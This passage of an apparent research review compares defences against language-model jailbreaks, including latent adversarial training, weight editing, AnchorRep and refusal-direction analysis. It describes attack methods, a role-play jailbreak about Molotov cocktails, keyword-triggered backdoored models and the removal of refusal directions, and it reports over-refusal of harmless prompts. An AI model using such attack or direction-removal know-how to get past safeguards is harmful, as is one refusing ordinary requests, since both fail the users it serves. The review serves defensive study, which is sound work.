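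As with circuit breakers, the attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against undefended Llama-3 was 54.0% under the HarmBench classifier and 8.9% under StrongREJECT. For Llama-2 with embedding training, the rates were 17.7% and 3.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar trends with both judges. They also jailbroke the Llama-3 model by hand, with a prompt from a supposed history student who asks about Molotov cocktails and then how to make one.

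Untargeted LAT, in which the optimizer only pushes the model away from refusing and has no harmful answer to aim for, left the model much more vulnerable to prefilling and GCG than targeted LAT did. The difference was small for most other attacks, and untargeted LAT did less damage to general performance.

### Later variants and comparisons

A jailbreak may work by making a harmful request look harmless inside the model. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, imitate this directly instead of searching for a new perturbation for each request. They compute the average difference $\hat D_l$ between activations on harmful and harmless requests at layer $l$, and subtract part of it from the activation $H_l$ of each harmful training request:

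$$\hat H_l=H_l-\lambda\,M_l\odot\hat D_l.$$

The mask $M_l$ keeps only the dimensions where the difference is most consistent across requests, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the subtraction. They then train the model to refuse despite the subtraction. When the model is in use, a second component, post-aware calibration, checks for requests that look harmful but aren't, and shifts their activations towards those of ordinary requests. They call the full method LATPC.

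They compared it on Llama-3-8B with both forms of LAT and with ReFAT, an earlier method that removes the refusal signal without a mask. The table gives ASR in percent on HarmBench and AdvBench requests. The "Random search" attack combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens. The last column is the share of 130 harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | GCG, HarmBench | PAIR, HarmBench | Random search, HarmBench | PAIR, AdvBench | Random search, AdvBench | Harmless refused |
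|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 62.4 | 91.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 10.0 |
| Refusal training | 12.6 | 40.3 | 87.4 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 18.6 |
| Untargeted LAT | 2.5 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 40.0 | 77.0 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 0.0 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 27.0 | 67.0 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 0.0 | 23.9 | 88.1 | 28.0 | 65.0 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 0.6 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 63.0 | 26.2 or 36.2 |

Yi and colleagues report LATPC's over-refusal rate as 26.2% in the main results and 36.2% in an ablation. The higher figure matches their claim that calibration reduced the rate by 16.1 points from 52.3%. If 36.2% is correct, LATPC refused more harmless requests than ReFAT and about as many as untargeted LAT.

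In the ablation, random search still succeeded 67.9% of the time on Llama-3 after LATPC's training without calibration. Calibration, which was intended to reduce over-refusal, therefore accounted for most of the drop to 13.8%. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Qwen2-7B, LATPC reduced PAIR's success rate only from 84.2% to 73.6%.

LAT's side effects look worse in tests from 2026. Le and colleagues found that after LAT, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 2% of the time with PAIR, 6% with TAP, and never in the other four attack conditions. But the model's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. On Llama-2, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.3 to 1.9, a far larger drop than Sheshadri and colleagues had reported. The two teams may have tested different checkpoints or prompted them differently.

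Over-refusal was even more severe. Le and colleagues' LAT version of Llama-3 refused 99.6% of OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. Merzouk and colleagues found that LAT raised the refusal rate from 53% to 99% on Qwen3-8B, a newer model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured almost no loss of compliance, but their harmless requests resembled the harmful ones only in style. These results make it hard to tell whether LAT models recognize harmful intent or avoid whole subjects, though they don't mean that the models refuse everything.

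LAT's strengths and weaknesses may both come from simplifying how a model represents refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) finds that LAT concentrates more of the variation in refusal activations along two directions than ordinary safety fine-tuning or embedding training does. This concentration could make the refusal signal easier for the model to use consistently, but also easier for an attacker with access to the activations to remove.

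### Attack styles can be replaced, but harmful requests may not be

The clearest evidence that LAT can work without knowing the input that triggers a behaviour comes from an experiment on backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a secret keyword appeared. They trained these models further on harmful and harmless answers from a separate dataset, without the keywords. They then used a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores, to compare responses to prompts containing the keywords. The average score was −9.3 before the further training, −6.3 after ordinary preference training, and 1.9 after preference training with LAT. The optimizer could produce the harmful behaviour without the trigger, but the training still needed examples of roughly that behaviour.

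The objective has the same limitation for jailbreaks because it runs over a fixed list of requests and, in the targeted version, searches for a particular harmful answer to each one. If the list contains a malware request but nothing about propaganda, the optimizer finds many ways to make the model write malware but is never rewarded for making it write propaganda. Protection could still spread to propaganda if both kinds of answer depend on the same internal signal, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) calls the narrow range of behaviours in the adversarial samples a fundamental limitation of LAT and proposes a version without target answers to broaden it.

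The LAT dataset has no published breakdown by harm category. Merzouk and colleagues report that it contains 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones. They also say the harmful prompts come from HarmBench, but Sheshadri and colleagues say they generated them from AdvBench examples. Keeping one request per group of similar requests reduces repetition, but it doesn't ensure that the dataset covers every kind of harm. If AdvBench resembles the older datasets surveyed in *SORRY-Bench*, the training set may have the same gaps.

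No LAT study seems to have trained on some harm categories and tested on others. Casper and colleagues held out classes of attack, and Yi and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests from the broad circuit breaker data. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a change of format when they added LAT to RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They trained the model on documents about biology and cybersecurity, then tested it with multiple-choice questions on both. Adding LAT lowered the biology score from 31.9% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing, and the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4%. Because both subjects were in the training data, these results don't test transfer to a new subject. Repeating the six-category circuit breaker experiment with LAT would test transfer to new harm categories. It should be feasible, since each of Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT runs took less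 than 12 hours on one GPU.

The comparison by Yi and colleagues suggests that the choice of requests may affect the results. Random search succeeded against the same model trained with targeted LAT 12.9% of the time on HarmBench but 67.0% of the time on AdvBench. Against the undefended model, the attack succeeded less often on AdvBench than on HarmBench, so the AdvBench requests weren't easier targets to begin with. Differences in how the team ran the attack on the two benchmarks could also explain the gap.

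Instead of holding out one category, Le and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training and used 66 short statements about personality. In a later refinement by Merzouk and colleagues, the model must disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while an optimizer perturbs its activations to make it agree. On Qwen3-8B, this brought the attack success rate to near zero for direct HarmBench requests and five jailbreaks. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard-1K rose from 53% to 66%, a much smaller increase than with ordinary LAT.

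This suggests that LAT needs no harmful requests, although the personality training may have strengthened refusals of many kinds of harm that these models had already learned from earlier, broader training. Mistral-7B is a partial counterexample, because it had much weaker safety training and its average ASR still fell by 82%. On Llama-2, Le and colleagues' balanced version of the method lowered GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%.

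The personality statements also can't account for the whole effect. Merzouk and colleagues found that statements with shuffled answers, or about unrelated traits such as artistic interests, could eventually bring ASR down to 5% as well, but with a much greater loss of general knowledge. Some of the protection may come from disrupting the model in general. Le and colleagues' method reduced Llama-3's average failure rate from 6.9% to 2.6% on further harm datasets, but on those datasets they compared it only with the original model, not with ordinary LAT.

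## Model editing and representation repulsion across harm categories

Circuit breakers and LAT change a model over many training steps. Model editing instead calculates a change to a few weight matrices directly. Researchers developed it to correct single stored facts. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) used it to make harmful words lead to a refusal, and *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that accept images. Both studies repeat the test in which circuit breakers did poorly on Llama-3. They edit a model for one HarmBench category and then attack it with requests from all six. The edits often protect against the other categories too, but a control experiment raises doubts about whether this protection has much to do with harm.

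### How the edit works

Each layer of a language model contains a block that ends by multiplying a vector by a weight matrix $W$. In the editing literature, the input vector is a key $k$ and the output vector is a value $v$, so $v=Wk$. The edit changes $W$ so that the keys of harmful words produce values that lead to a refusal.

1. GPT-4 picks out the word or phrase that makes each request harmful, such as "bomb".
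2. GPT-4 writes five sentences containing that word. The model reads them, and the average of its keys at the word becomes $k^*$.
3. An optimizer searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer the harmful request with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the model's answer when someone merely asks what the word means.
4. With all the keys collected in a matrix $K$ and all the target values in $V$, a formula gives the new weights:

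$$\hat W=W+(V-WK)\,K^{\top}\big(C+KK^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $C$ represents the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces and limits the edit in those directions. In practice, the edit covers layers 7 and 8 on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, which has weaker safety training.

The formula also determines when an edit for one word affects another. If the edit has a single key $k$, the output for any other key $k'$ changes by

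$$\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{1+k^{\top}C^{-1}k}\,(v^*-Wk).$$

In two dimensions, with $C$ as the identity matrix and $k$ = (3, 4), the denominator is 26. The output for the edited word moves 25/26, or 96%, of the way to its target. A word with the key (4, 3) gets 92% of the full change, and one with the key (5, 0) gets 58%. A word with the key (4, −3), which is at a right angle to $k$, gets none. Editing for "malware" therefore affects "propaganda" only if the model's keys for the two words overlap in directions that ordinary text uses little.

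### Editing one category and testing all six

For the category test, Wang and colleagues made six versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each edited for the harmful words of one HarmBench category, and attacked them all with GCG and AutoDAN. In *EVA*, Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images. They used Hades, an attack that hides the harmful content in the picture and keeps the text prompt harmless. Across all of HarmBench, GCG succeeded 42% of the time and AutoDAN 23% against the unedited Llama 2, and Hades succeeded 38% of the time against the unedited LLaVA.

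According to the DELMAN study, editing a model for a single harm category lowered the attack success rate in others "in many cases". For example, an edit for chemical and biological requests also reduced attack success on general harm and misinformation. The same category was the least useful one for training circuit breakers.

A related experiment applied four edits in succession, each for one category from a different set of harmful requests. The table gives GCG's success rate in percent on each whole set and the MT-Bench score. "Refusal fine-tuning" means training small adapters on refusals that GPT-4 wrote for the 200 HarmBench requests used in the full edit.

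| Change to Llama-2-7B-Chat | HarmBench | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 39 | 46 | 45 | 6.89 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 13 | 2 | 50 | 32 | 6.90 |
| Full edit, harmful words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.31 |
| Full edit, harmless words | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5.09 |
| Four single-category edits, case 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.35 |
| Four single-category edits, case 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6.64 |

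The four narrow edits lowered the average from 43% to between 3% and 4%. This is weaker evidence of transfer than a single edit would give, because the four datasets overlap in subject and the four edited categories may cover much of their content. Categories edited earlier stayed protected after the later edits.

Refusal fine-tuning, by contrast, worked on AdvBench but made results on JailbreakBench slightly worse, although it used as many HarmBench requests as the full edit. Evidently, one defence can fail on requests from a new dataset while another works, even when the harms are broadly familiar. The HarmBench column doesn't test the full edits or the fine-tuning on unseen requests, since both used those 200 requests.

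### Whether the harmful words matter

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to keys shared across harm categories. When they projected the keys of harmful words onto two dimensions, the categories overlapped heavily. But keys have thousands of dimensions, and groups that overlap in two can still be separate in the full space.

Their own control counts against this explanation. In the row marked "harmless words", they edited the third-to-last word of each request instead of the harmful one, such as "in" in the HarmBench request "Write a message threatening someone into not voting in an election". Attaching a refusal to these words cut GCG's success rate almost as much as attaching it to the harmful words. Protection can therefore spread across all four datasets without a shared representation of harm.

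The MT-Bench score fell more, to 5.09, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how often the harmless words appear in legitimate questions. The edit for harmful words may have a similar but smaller effect, since it also lowered Llama 2's score, from 6.89 to 6.31. On Vicuna, however, the score rose slightly, from 6.77 to 6.84, while the average attack success rate fell from 82.1% to 6.7%, so a general loss of ability can't explain the protection there. The side-effect tests were MT-Bench and seven ordinary tasks such as summarization. None of them focuses on harmless questions that contain dangerous words, where excess refusals would be most likely.

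A second comparison, in *EVA*, also suggests that the choice of words matters less than expected. When Llama-2-7B-Chat replaced GPT-4o in picking the harmful words, just 54.5% of its choices matched GPT-4o's, but GCG's average success rate rose only from 0.25% to 1.75%. The MT-Bench score fell to 5.39.

Another possible explanation is simply that GCG suffixes are fragile. An attacker optimizes each one against a particular set of weights, so almost any change to them might break it. Wang and colleagues tested this by regenerating the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks against the edited models. The table gives average success rates in percent over the three attacks and four datasets.

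| Model | Unedited | Edited, original attacks | Edited, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 1.2 | 11.3 |

The fragility of the attacks explains little of the protection on the two Llama models and some of it on Qwen2.5. GCG is also a fairer test here than against circuit breakers, because it optimizes for an answer that begins with agreement, which is what a refusal-based edit has to prevent. However, these results come from full edits. If the single-category edits were tested only against attacks optimized on the original model, fragility could still explain part of the transfer between categories.

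The shared refusal sentence seems to matter more than the words. In another ablation on Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a detailed refusal written for each request. GCG then succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the single sentence and 54.5% for the unedited model. They suggest that a small edit can enforce one simple behaviour but not many different ones. With a single target, edits for malware and propaganda both push the model towards the same sentence, so each also gives some protection against the other category.

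### Typed text and pictures as unseen attack styles

The image experiments in *EVA* test generalization to an unseen way of asking rather than an unseen kind of harm. A model that accepts images cuts each one into patches and converts them into image tokens, which it processes alongside the text. For each input, the edit targets the one image token that receives the most attention when the model processes the harmful word, because that token is likely to represent the harmful part of the picture.

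The test requests come from MM-SafetyBench and take three forms: a generated picture of the harmful subject, an image of typed harmful words, and both together. Wang and colleagues made similar images for HarmBench requests and used different parts of them to edit separate versions of two models. "Picture area of combined images" means that the model received both the picture and the typed text during the edit, but only tokens outside the typed text were eligible. All figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

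| Edited on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: picture | Typed text | Both | InternVL3.5-8B: picture | Typed text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 40 | 51 | 14 | 48 | 48 |
| Typed text only | 10 | 0 | 40 | 13 | 2 | 39 |
| Typed area of combined images | 5 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 27 |
| Pictures only | 0 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 36 | 16 |
| Picture area of combined images | 1 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 17 | 7 |
| Words in text prompts only | 4 | 19 | 22 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
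| Text prompts and images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, editing on typed text alone stopped the typed attack but barely affected the picture attack. Editing on pictures alone stopped the picture attack and also cut the typed attack's success rate from 40% to 18%. InternVL3.5 showed the same pattern, though editing on pictures reduced the typed attack less. The transfer therefore runs mainly from pictures to text, although picture attacks started at success rates of only 11% and 14%, which left less to reduce.

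A defence that works against each element of an attack separately can still fail when they are combined. After the edit on typed text, Qwen2.5-VL complied with none of the typed requests and 10% of the pictures, but with 40% of the requests that combined them. Adding a picture apparently changes how the model processes the typed words, so the edited key no longer matches. Editing the typed area of combined images lowered compliance with the combined requests to 25%, which fits this account. Wang and colleagues conclude that an edit made in a richer context generalizes better.

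The edit in the text-prompt row used no image tokens, so it is closer to the test of formats that the circuit breaker experiments lacked. It cut the combined attack's success rate by more than half on Qwen2.5-VL and by about four fifths on InternVL3.5, but only from 37% to 33% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yet on LLaVA the same text edit lowered the success rate of FigStep, an attack that presents the harmful instruction as an image of text, from 33% to 5% on HarmBench requests. Transfer from text to images evidently depends on the attack as much as on the format.

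Some of the apparent transfer could come from general damage to the model. When Wang and colleagues edited a random image token instead of the one with the most attention, Qwen2.5-VL's attack success rate dropped to zero, but its score on MM-Vet-v2, a test of general ability with images, fell from 56.9 to 10.4. The full edit left that score at 55.5. They don't report this score for the edits restricted to pictures or typed text, so the drop from 40% to 18% might be partly due to such damage. Damage is less likely to explain why the typed-text edit failed to stop picture attacks, since a badly damaged model would have resisted both kinds.

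### AnchorRep: pushing representations away from another model's

AnchorRep defends against suffixes that an attacker optimizes on one model and reuses on another. Wertheizer and colleagues found that, within a model family, pairs with more similar activations shared more successful GCG suffixes, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so similarity can't fully explain why suffixes transfer. They still designed AnchorRep to make a model's activations less like those of a frozen second model, the anchor.

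The two models may have activation vectors of different lengths, which rules out comparing them directly. AnchorRep compares relationships between prompts instead. For each model, it takes the activation at the last token of every prompt, subtracts the average, and fills a table $K$ with the dot product of each pair of prompts. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is then the cosine similarity between the two tables:

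$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K_1,K_2\rangle}{\lVert K_1\rVert\,\lVert K_2\rVert}.$$

If both models place the same prompts close together and the same prompts far apart, CKA is near 1. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{CKA}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{refusal}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{coherency}}+\varepsilon\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}+\delta\,\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}.$$

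Lowering $\mathcal L_{\text{CKA}}$ pushes the two models apart but doesn't determine where the activations go. The refusal term therefore pulls activations on harmful prompts towards a direction computed from example refusals. The coherency term keeps activations close to the original model's, weighting harmless and borderline prompts five times as heavily as harmful ones. The KL term does the same for output probabilities on harmless text. The last term trains directly on written refusals and applies only to models that refuse weakly to begin with.

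The training data consists of only 30 random harmful prompts from AdvBench, 500 harmless texts from WikiText-2 and 200 harmless prompts that look dangerous. Wertheizer and colleagues chose which prompts the CKA term acts on separately for each model. For some models they considered harmless prompts alone, or all prompts, because this can make training more stable. Like the edit on harmless words, this kind of defence may protect a model without singling out harmful content.

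On held-out AdvBench requests with suffixes from 19 other models, AnchorRep lowered the attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 36% to 1.1%, and the rate was at or below 1.1% on all five models tested. Unlike the retrained circuit breakers in the same study, AnchorRep produced no garbled answers to harmless prompts, but Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 12.8 percentage points on one measure of over-refusal.

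HarmBench is a better test of breadth because none of its requests came from the training set. The average success rate across the five models fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. On Mistral it fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, so if all five models count equally, the average for the other four fell only from about 3.7% to 2.9%. With a starting rate this low, most categories had little room to improve. The test also used just 100 HarmBench prompts. If they followed the benchmark's proportions, about six concerned harassment, and a single request could change that category's rate by several points.

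The experiment also does not hold out a harm category. Wertheizer and colleagues drew the 30 training prompts at random from a general collection, so a drop in attack success on cybercrime prompts, for example, could reflect training on cybercrime. The result suggests that a defence against reused suffixes needs very few harmful examples. The evidence is weaker for attacks that rephrase the request, such as TAP, which still succeeded 42% of the time on the defended Llama-3, compared with 50% before.

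### Unlearning a chosen domain

RMU, the 2024 method whose loss Zou and colleagues tried in place of their own, has a different aim, which is to remove a model's knowledge of chosen domains, such as biology and cybersecurity, and leave everything else intact. A model can meet that aim by losing its knowledge of pathogens even if it still writes propaganda. Tests of general ability outside the chosen domains therefore measure collateral damage and don't show whether protection reaches other harms. Results for jailbreaks are mixed. In tests by Wertheizer and colleagues, GCG suffixes optimized against a Mistral model defended with RMU succeeded 73% of the time. Zou and colleagues got a far lower rate on Mistral with the same loss and the broad circuit breaker set. The data may explain much of that difference, but the attacks and training settings could too.

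### Why narrow edits transferred and narrow rerouting on Llama-3 did not

The two approaches do about equally well with broad data. In *EVA*, Wang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 7.3% for circuit breakers on Vicuna and 6.7% for their own edit. The gap appears when the data covers one category, so a difference in the methods' overall strength probably doesn't explain it.

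The starting success rate doesn't explain it either, at least for GCG. GCG succeeded 42% of the time on the unedited Llama 2, and the six attacks in the rerouting experiment averaged about 43% on the undefended Llama-3.

The choice of attack probably explains some of the difference. GCG and AutoDAN have to get a request past the model's refusal, which is where the edit acts. The rerouting experiment also included prefilling and RepE, which together contributed about two thirds of the undefended Llama-3's average. DELMAN and EVA were not tested against either attack. But Llama-3 trained only on cybercrime still complied with at least 70% of the misinformation requests under the other four attacks, so its training would have generalized poorly even without prefilling and RepE.

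The base model could also matter. Llama 2 already refused readily. PAIR succeeded against it only 2% of the time on HarmBench, and the DELMAN tests kept its default system prompt, which tells it not to give harmful answers. A slight increase in its tendency to refuse may be enough to protect such a model on every subject. PAIR succeeded against Llama-3 18.7% of the time in tests by Zou and colleagues, which used a different setup.

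The most plausible explanation for the difference is that every edit leads to the same refusal, whatever the category, while rerouting has no shared target. The ablation with tailored refusals showed how much protection depends on that shared refusal. Under rerouting, Llama-3 could learn to break down on malware requests without learning to do so on propaganda, and the refusals in its retain set may even have trained it to keep the two apart. If so, the edits transfer because refusing is a general behaviour, which would also make edited models prone to refusing harmless requests.

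These explanations make different predictions. If the target explains the difference, an edit for cybercrime on Llama-3-8B should also protect against misinformation under the same attacks, where rerouting failed. Repeating the edit on harmless words from the same cybercrime requests would show how much of that protection depends on targeting harmful content. Testing the model on harmless questions about elections and vaccines would show how much the edit impairs its answers to them.

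## Do different harms and attacks share an internal representation?

Whether training on one kind of harm protects against another depends partly on how a model represents the two. If answers about malware, propaganda and fraud all produce activations with a common component, a defence that disrupts this component should work on all three after training on one. If each harm produces separate activations, developers need examples from every category. Similarly, jailbreaks that look different to a reader may cause the same change inside the model, or each may cause a different one. The evidence suggests that the activations that lead to refusal are largely common to all subjects, while those that represent the harm itself vary more.

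### What partial sharing predicts

Suppose a model with three-dimensional activations represents a malware answer as (4, 3, 0) and a propaganda answer as (4, 0, 3). Both vectors have 4 units in a shared direction, and each has 3 units in a direction the other lacks, so the cosine between them is 16/25, or 0.64.

Now suppose that training on malware teaches the model to erase the component of every activation along the malware vector. The malware activation disappears. The propaganda vector has a component of 3.2 units in that direction, and erasing it leaves (1.44, −1.92, 3). Training on malware has therefore removed 41% of the propaganda activation's squared length, leaving 59%.

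Training on more categories removes more. Let $s$ be the length of the shared component and $k$ the length of each category's own component, with all the own components at right angles to each other. The vectors for $n$ trained categories then average to one with a shared component of length $s$ and a remainder of length only $k/\sqrt{n}$. By symmetry, whatever the training erases from a held-out vector lies along this average, so it erases the following fraction of the squared length:

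$$F_n=\frac{s^4}{(s^2+k^2)(s^2+k^2/n)}.$$

| Shared length, own length | 1 category | 2 categories | 5 categories | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4, 3 | 41% | 50% | 58% | 64% |
| 3, 4 | 13% | 19% | 27% | 36% |
| 0, 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each added category contributes less than the one before. The total can't exceed $s^2/(s^2+k^2)$, because the held-out category's own component never occurs in training. These percentages don't translate directly into attack success rates, because a model might stop writing propaganda after losing a tenth of the activation or continue after losing half. Real categories can also overlap in pairs, as hacking and fraud probably do.

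### Refusal directions

The best-known evidence for sharing concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) covers 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations on 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. They did this at many layers and token positions and kept the vector that controlled refusal best. With $\hat r$ as that vector scaled to length 1, they removed it from every activation $x$:

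$$x'=x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x.$$

The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

One direction can therefore control refusal on many subjects. But the harmful requests came from four mixed datasets, so the experiment didn't hold out any category. Averaging over many subjects also shrinks whatever is specific to each, as in the vector example, so a direction computed this way will consist mostly of the shared component.

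*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These include refusals of hate speech, help with crime, professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

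Adding any of these directions had much the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of the prompts that called for refusal, but also at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the directions gave a different result, shown in the table as the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused.

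| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of refusal (range over 11) | 1–74 | 14–39 | 0–14 |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87 | 70 | 81 |

The vector example suggests why addition transfers better than removal. A direction for one kind of refusal contains some of the shared component, so researchers can add more of that direction until it supplies enough of the shared component to cause refusal. They can't strengthen a removal in the same way. Erasing the direction of (4, 3, 0) from (4, 0, 3) leaves 1.44 of the 4 units of the shared component.

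It is less clear how well removing a direction transfers between kinds of safety refusal. Joad and colleagues write that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, yet their general safety direction reversed only 2% of all refusals on Gemma and 14% on Llama-3. They also analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, but many others appeared in only one or a few.

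*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) also reports more than one direction, finding a dominant refusal direction and several smaller ones in a Llama 3 8B model trained to refuse jailbreaks. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports multiple independent directions and shows that intervening on one direction may still affect another at right angles to it. A low cosine between two harms' directions therefore doesn't establish that a defence against one harm will leave the other unaffected.

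### Harmfulness directions

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at two token positions. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. At the last formatting token after the request, they clustered by whether the model refused. The researchers measured a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

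Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can cause a refusal. To tell their effects apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction evidently pushes the model towards words of refusal, whatever the question.

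*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This may be why single-category edits, which all lead to the same refusal, transferred better than narrow rerouting did on Llama-3.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate, on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' weight vectors, which would mean that the different harms share almost all of their representation.

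The study's design probably exaggerates how much the harms share a representation. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful questions from what seem to be the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Any difference in style between the harmful questions and the Alpaca prompts would appear in all 55 vectors. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on test data of the same kind, but only 65% when Shah and colleagues combined them and tested them on HarmBench requests and arithmetic problems. The probes for weapons and data theft also gave high scores to some of the same irrelevant words, including the place names Halifax and Fairfield.

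*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* suggests how well such cues can separate harmful from harmless prompts. It describes harm directions for several categories at successive stages of one model's training, again with Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples. Even at initialization, before the model had learned anything, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts better than chance. The separation was almost perfect for violence and privacy, and rewriting the prompts to remove overlapping words didn't change that.

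### Overlap between safety-related weights

Researchers can also look for sharing in a model's weights. Several published methods score weights or neurons by how much they contribute to safe behaviour and call the top-scoring ones a safety region. If these methods identify something common to all harms, the regions found from different datasets should coincide. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, measured this by dividing the number of weights or neurons found in every region by the number found in at least one:

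$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|S_1\cap\dots\cap S_n|}{|S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n|}.$$

Three scoring methods gave overlaps of 0.28 to 0.72 across ten datasets that each mixed several harms, on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When Li and colleagues excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary requests, the overlaps fell to between 0.14 and 0.37. A fourth method, based on adapter weights, gave 0.01 on Mistral and about 0.4 on two other models.

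They then drew each dataset from a single category, such as cybercrime, drugs or violence. For two methods that score individual weights, pairs of categories with more similar requests had more overlap, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For a method that scores neurons, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. But an overlap well below 1 doesn't mean that the regions are separate. Two random selections of 3% of the weights would have an expected overlap of about 0.015, and ten would have practically none. Most of the measured values are far above that, which fits partial sharing better than either extreme. Overlap is also weak evidence about behaviour. In deletion experiments by Orgad and colleagues, removing weights found with one harm reduced other harms, which is more direct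 evidence that some of the shared weights matter.

### Vectors taken from one type of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran a comparable test for attacks, using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked on a model, they subtracted the model's activations on the plain requests from its activations on the same requests with the jailbreak, then averaged the differences to get a vector. On four models that are easy to jailbreak, these vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 with each other.

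They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it responded to jailbreaks that had succeeded before, mostly of other types. They repeated this with random vectors of the same length and with jailbreak vectors from which they had removed the harmfulness direction. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Without harmfulness direction |
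|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 66.2 | 2.3 | 48.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 56.5 | 2.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 61.3 | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| MPT-7B | 71.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.3 | 0.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.3 | 2.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.2 | 14.1 | 35.4 |

Even the vector from GCG, whose suffixes are unreadable, stopped every attack on the three models where the researchers tested it. The last column suggests that jailbreaks share a reduction in harmfulness on most models, though not on MPT. They also seem to share something else on most models, since the remaining vectors still worked better than random ones.

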